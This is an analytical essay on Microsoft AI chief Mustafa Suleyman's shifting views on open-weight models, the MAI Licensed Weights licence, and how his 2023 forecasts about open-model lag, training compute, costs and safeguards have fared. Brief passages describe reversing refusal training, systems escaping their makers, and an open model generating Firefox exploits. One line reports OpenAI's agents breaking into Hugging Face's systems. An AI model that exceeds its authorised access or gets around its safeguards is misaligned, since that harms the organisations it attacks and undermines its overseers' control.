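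Asked about the letter, he said that Microsoft was very pragmatic and that its main job was to give customers the best performance. This is a thin endorsement. The signatories, led by Microsoft, had argued that open models are good for competition, security and American leadership. He repeated none of those arguments, and the reason he gave would justify closed weights just as well if customers wanted them.

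The rest of the interview was mostly about Microsoft's independence from suppliers. He said that relying on other companies' models was unsustainable for a business worth trillions of dollars. Building its own models would give Microsoft long-term autonomy, which he thought it already had in transcription, image generation and cybersecurity. Microsoft would still offer OpenAI and Anthropic models to customers they suited better. He also expected demand for running models to explode across every industry.

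These answers suggest why open weights might appeal to him commercially. A free MAI model could win back customers drifting towards DeepSeek or Kimi, and many of them would still need to rent computers to run it. The headline service Newsquawk read his remark as a defensive response to Chinese competition. It also cautioned that when large software companies float ideas like this, they usually take a long time to release anything, if they ever do.

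杨 reports that he then called on the industry to agree on safeguards before anyone deployed more capable models. He also backed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder, for the American industry to regulate itself. He said that the precautionary principle would soon matter more than ever, and that developers would first have to take steps to prove they could deliver safe models. Guancha's account omits these remarks, so the only source for them is one translated report.

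Under the precautionary principle, anyone who wants to do something that might cause grave harm has to show that it is safe, and critics do not have to show that it is dangerous. Six days earlier, Microsoft had signed a letter that took nearly the opposite position. The letter's signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which leaves the burden of proof with the critics. Suleyman could reply that the letter concerns what governments may forbid, while he was describing what responsible companies should do voluntarily. That view is consistent, and plenty of industries hold it about themselves, but it works badly for open weights. Voluntary restraint by American laboratories would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, and one company that does not hold back can make its model available to everyone.

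His two messages are consistent if he had different models in mind. Microsoft could publish a small or medium-sized MAI model that adds little to what people can already download, and hold back a much stronger one until somebody has shown that it is safe. He had made that distinction in 2023, when he welcomed Llama 2 and worried about its successors, but neither account reports him making it in July 2026. He did not say which models Microsoft might open, how capable they could be, or what test they would have to pass. He had also written in June that he expects frontier training compute to grow another thousandfold within three years, so a willingness to publish this year's models would reveal little about whether he would publish those of 2029.

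His support for self-regulation is also milder than the government licensing he had proposed to Axios in 2023, though he did not repudiate regulation. *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (Gao, 2026) reports that in September he argued that people should not automatically regard regulation as bad and that companies should not create things they cannot control. The second remark is probably not about publishing weights, because he was talking about what companies create, where the usual worry is a system that escapes its makers. It does resemble an argument against open weights, since the letter's own signatories admit that developers lose control on release.

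### Licensed weights

At its annual Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced a licence for its MAI models called MAI Licensed Weights. Companies can adapt a model's weights to their own needs but may run the model only in Azure, according to Dobler (2026) in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*. Maldonado (2026) explains in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* that the model runs in the customer's own part of Azure and that Microsoft does not publish the weights. He cites AT&T as an early user, with costs 50 times lower.

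In July, on its page for the open letter, Microsoft defined open-weight models as those "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". This offer meets only part of that definition. A licensee can modify an MAI model but can't move it to another cloud or to their own hardware, and the offer gives nothing to anyone without a contract.

The licence gives customers some of what the signatories had praised. They can build on a strong model without training one from scratch, and keep what they train into it. They don't get the freedom to change suppliers, because the model works only in Azure and ties them to it more firmly than before. Independent researchers also gain little, because they can't examine the weights without first becoming customers.

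For limiting proliferation, the arrangement is much closer to a closed model than to an open one. Microsoft knows who its licensees are, owns the machines and can end the contract. These controls work only if Microsoft can stop the file from leaving Azure, and each additional customer environment is another place to guard. Microsoft also has a commercial reason for the restriction, because it earns money whenever someone runs a model on Azure, so the licence isn't proof that Suleyman's old worry motivated the restriction.

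The case for withholding the weights is strongest for MAI Cyber 2 Flash, one of the seven new models his unit released at the conference. The model, listed in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft sells it to defenders, who can search large bodies of code for weaknesses. Attackers would like to do the same search, and a low price helps both groups. Even if Zuckerberg is right that defenders would have the advantage, the case for restricting this model is much stronger than it ever was for Llama 2.

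As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have published the weights of any model that Suleyman's unit trained from scratch. He had said in July that Microsoft was considering a release, but it had not happened, and the licence had come instead.

On 22 November he promised a different kind of openness. He shared an article by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and wrote that Microsoft fully supported OpenAI's call for more transparency and would share its progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. 界面新闻's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, had also published details of its MAI-2 base model. IT之家's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) adds that he described everybody in the industry as working towards safe AI that truly benefits humanity. Such information helps outsiders judge how fast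 models are improving, as the audits of scale he had proposed to Wiblin were meant to do, but it does not let anyone run MAI-2.

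## How his predictions about open models have fared

Suleyman gave his fullest statement on open models in September 2023, long enough ago to check most of the forecasts in it. Open models have caught up much faster than he expected, and training runs appear to have grown much more slowly.

### How far behind open models are

In that interview with 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said he was "pretty confident" that open source would "consistently stay two to three years behind the frontier" for at least five years. That period runs until September 2028, but the forecast has already failed because the best open models now trail the frontier by months.

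Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many benchmark tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date.

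This method favors open models, because the researchers recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When they required its actual score to be higher, which is closer to what most people mean by catching up, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap gives a similar figure. Open models were eight points behind, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is roughly seven months of progress.

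The true lag may be longer still, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with secret questions. That gives some support to Suleyman's complaint this May that models built by distillation are weaker than they look. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and Epoch AI can't score a model that nobody outside has tested. But even ten months is less than half of two years, the low end of his forecast.

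The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched it. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. The lag will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

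Open models' lag in dangerous abilities matters more to Suleyman's argument than their average lag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models on hacking tasks this summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. A lag of a few months can still mean a big difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

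Suleyman's guess was more reasonable when he made it. The largest version of Llama 2 scored 113 on Epoch AI's index and the first version of GPT-4 scored 126, a gap of 13 points compared with eight recently. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the gap between open and closed models briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

His worry is more urgent because the lag is shorter than he predicted. If open models were two or three years behind closed ones, governments would have that long to study a dangerous closed model before anyone could download an equally capable one. AISI describes the lag as time for cyber defenders to prepare, and it is now about half a year.

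### A thousand times larger

Suleyman worried about models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, the leading model of that year, so his range runs from 2.1 × 10²⁷ to 2.1 × 10²⁹. The table compares that range with some of the largest training runs that have public estimates. The figure for Llama 3.1 is Meta's own, and the other estimates are Epoch AI's.

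| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, open, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |
| GPT-4, closed, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, open, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| Grok 4, closed, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| Bottom of Suleyman's range | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 100 |
| His forecast for September 2026 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 1,000 |
| Top of his range | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 |

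No known model has reached the bottom of the range. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, is about one-fortieth the size of the one he expected by this autumn. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative and has no estimate for most of the leading closed models of 2026, so someone may have trained a larger model. Its data also stop in May, before Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo came out.

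A hidden training run a thousand times the size of GPT-4's is unlikely, though, because of its cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Suleyman told Wiblin that each new generation of chips gives two to three times as much computing per dollar. After two generations, a run 1,000 times larger would still cost between $11 billion and $25 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

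Suleyman also said in that interview that a single $10 billion training run was at least five years away. By his own figures for chips, this hardly fits with his forecast of a thousandfold increase in scale in three years. His cost forecast has held up so far, but his scale forecast almost certainly has not.

His prediction about his own company was less accurate. He predicted that Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the 2023 frontier models by March 2025, but he left for Microsoft a year before that deadline. xAI, which had far more computing power than Inflection, released Grok 4 four months after the deadline, and the model was still only 24 times larger than GPT-4.

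The abilities he worried about may be closer than this suggests, because developers now get more from each calculation. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Grok 4's 147. Moonshot trained it with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's total and about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's. Better data and model designs explain part of the saving. Distillation may explain some of it too, since the compute used to train the stronger model is not counted in the total for the model that copies it.

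A rough correction for efficiency changes the assessment of his trigger. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that the cost of developing a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, developers in July 2025 needed only about one-thirteenth of the compute that the same result had taken when GPT-4 came out. Grok 4's training run would then have been equivalent to about 300 times GPT-4's, well inside Suleyman's range, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would have been equivalent to about 14 times, which is outside it. But Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score with even less compute than DeepSeek used, so the correction probably understates what the best open developers have achieved.

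If a government had written Suleyman's trigger into law as a limit on compute, the law would not have restricted any known open model, even though several are far more capable than GPT-4.

### Smaller and cheaper models

Suleyman was right that models would shrink. He expected the number of parameters needed for a given ability, and with it the cost of running a model, to keep falling for at least three to five years. He thought the total compute for training would not fall "hugely", but it fell more than he expected.

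The most direct evidence about size is an August 2025 finding, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Someone with a gaming computer could therefore privately run models roughly as capable as those the best laboratories were selling a year earlier.

Prices have fallen even faster than he suggested. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first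 reaches a score, and two years later the rate has slowed to a little under fivefold a year.

Better technology explains only part of that fall in prices. Competition cuts profit margins, and investors may be covering some of the companies' losses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, and attributes only about threefold to better methods after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Open models are also cheap by today's standards. AISI paid about $85 to run Anthropic's Opus 4.5 through a long simulated attack on a company network. It estimated that the same amount of use would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, which got as far as Opus 4.5, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not.

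These trends would continue even if a government stopped developers from publishing frontier weights. Another developer could train a model with the same abilities for a third of the cost a year later and a ninth the year after that. A run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in a little over four years, which many more organisations could afford, including some in countries without the rule. Limiting the release of frontier weights therefore only delays the spread of a capability. To prevent the spread, governments would have to restrict smaller models every year, until the rule covered university departments and eventually hobbyists.

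A delay can still be useful if people use the time. Four years is enough to repair a great deal of software, and might be enough to prepare vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. Suleyman's book describes containment partly as a way to gain time, and these figures suggest that time is most of what a limit on open release could provide.

### Removing safeguards and restoring knowledge

Suleyman's defence of Llama 2 assumed that trained-in refusals are hard to remove and that filtered-out knowledge is hard to restore. He was wrong about refusals, since AISI reports that people with a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily.

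The claim about missing knowledge has fared better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute. The filtered models did far worse on questions about that material and about as well as the others on everything else. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

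Rathi and Radford (2026) took the idea further in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. Filtering also worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute.

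Both results support Suleyman, but filtering has a major limitation. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or gave the model a search tool, and a stronger model will make better use of that information. The models in both experiments were also much smaller than Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open. Hacking skills would be much harder to filter out, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software faults has most of the skills it needs to attack software.

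Filtering also protects only the models whose developers choose to do it. Filtering would be a sensible condition for open release, and Suleyman could have proposed it in 2023, since he already believed it would work.

### Evidence of harm

Suleyman told Wiblin that AI "clearly lowers the barrier to entry" for making a dangerous compound or pathogen, because it can coach somebody through laboratory problems. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned some to use leading AI models, while the rest had only the internet.

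The AI made no significant difference to how many participants completed the core tasks. About four people with the AI (5.2%) did so, compared with about five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

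This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist, and it suggests that Suleyman was right not to worry about the much weaker Llama 2. It doesn't show that AI gives no help, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the plausible range includes more than a doubling. It also doesn't show how much AI would help someone with a biology degree, who would be a more likely attacker than a beginner.

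The models have also improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest available when the trial began, scores 147 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. By April 2026 anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scores 152, and Moonshot has since published two stronger models. The index doesn't measure how well a model would coach a beginner in a laboratory, so finding out would require repeating the trial with current models.

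The evidence of danger is more direct for hacking. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems this year. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, since the attacks worked on people who had not yet received fixes the developers had already published.
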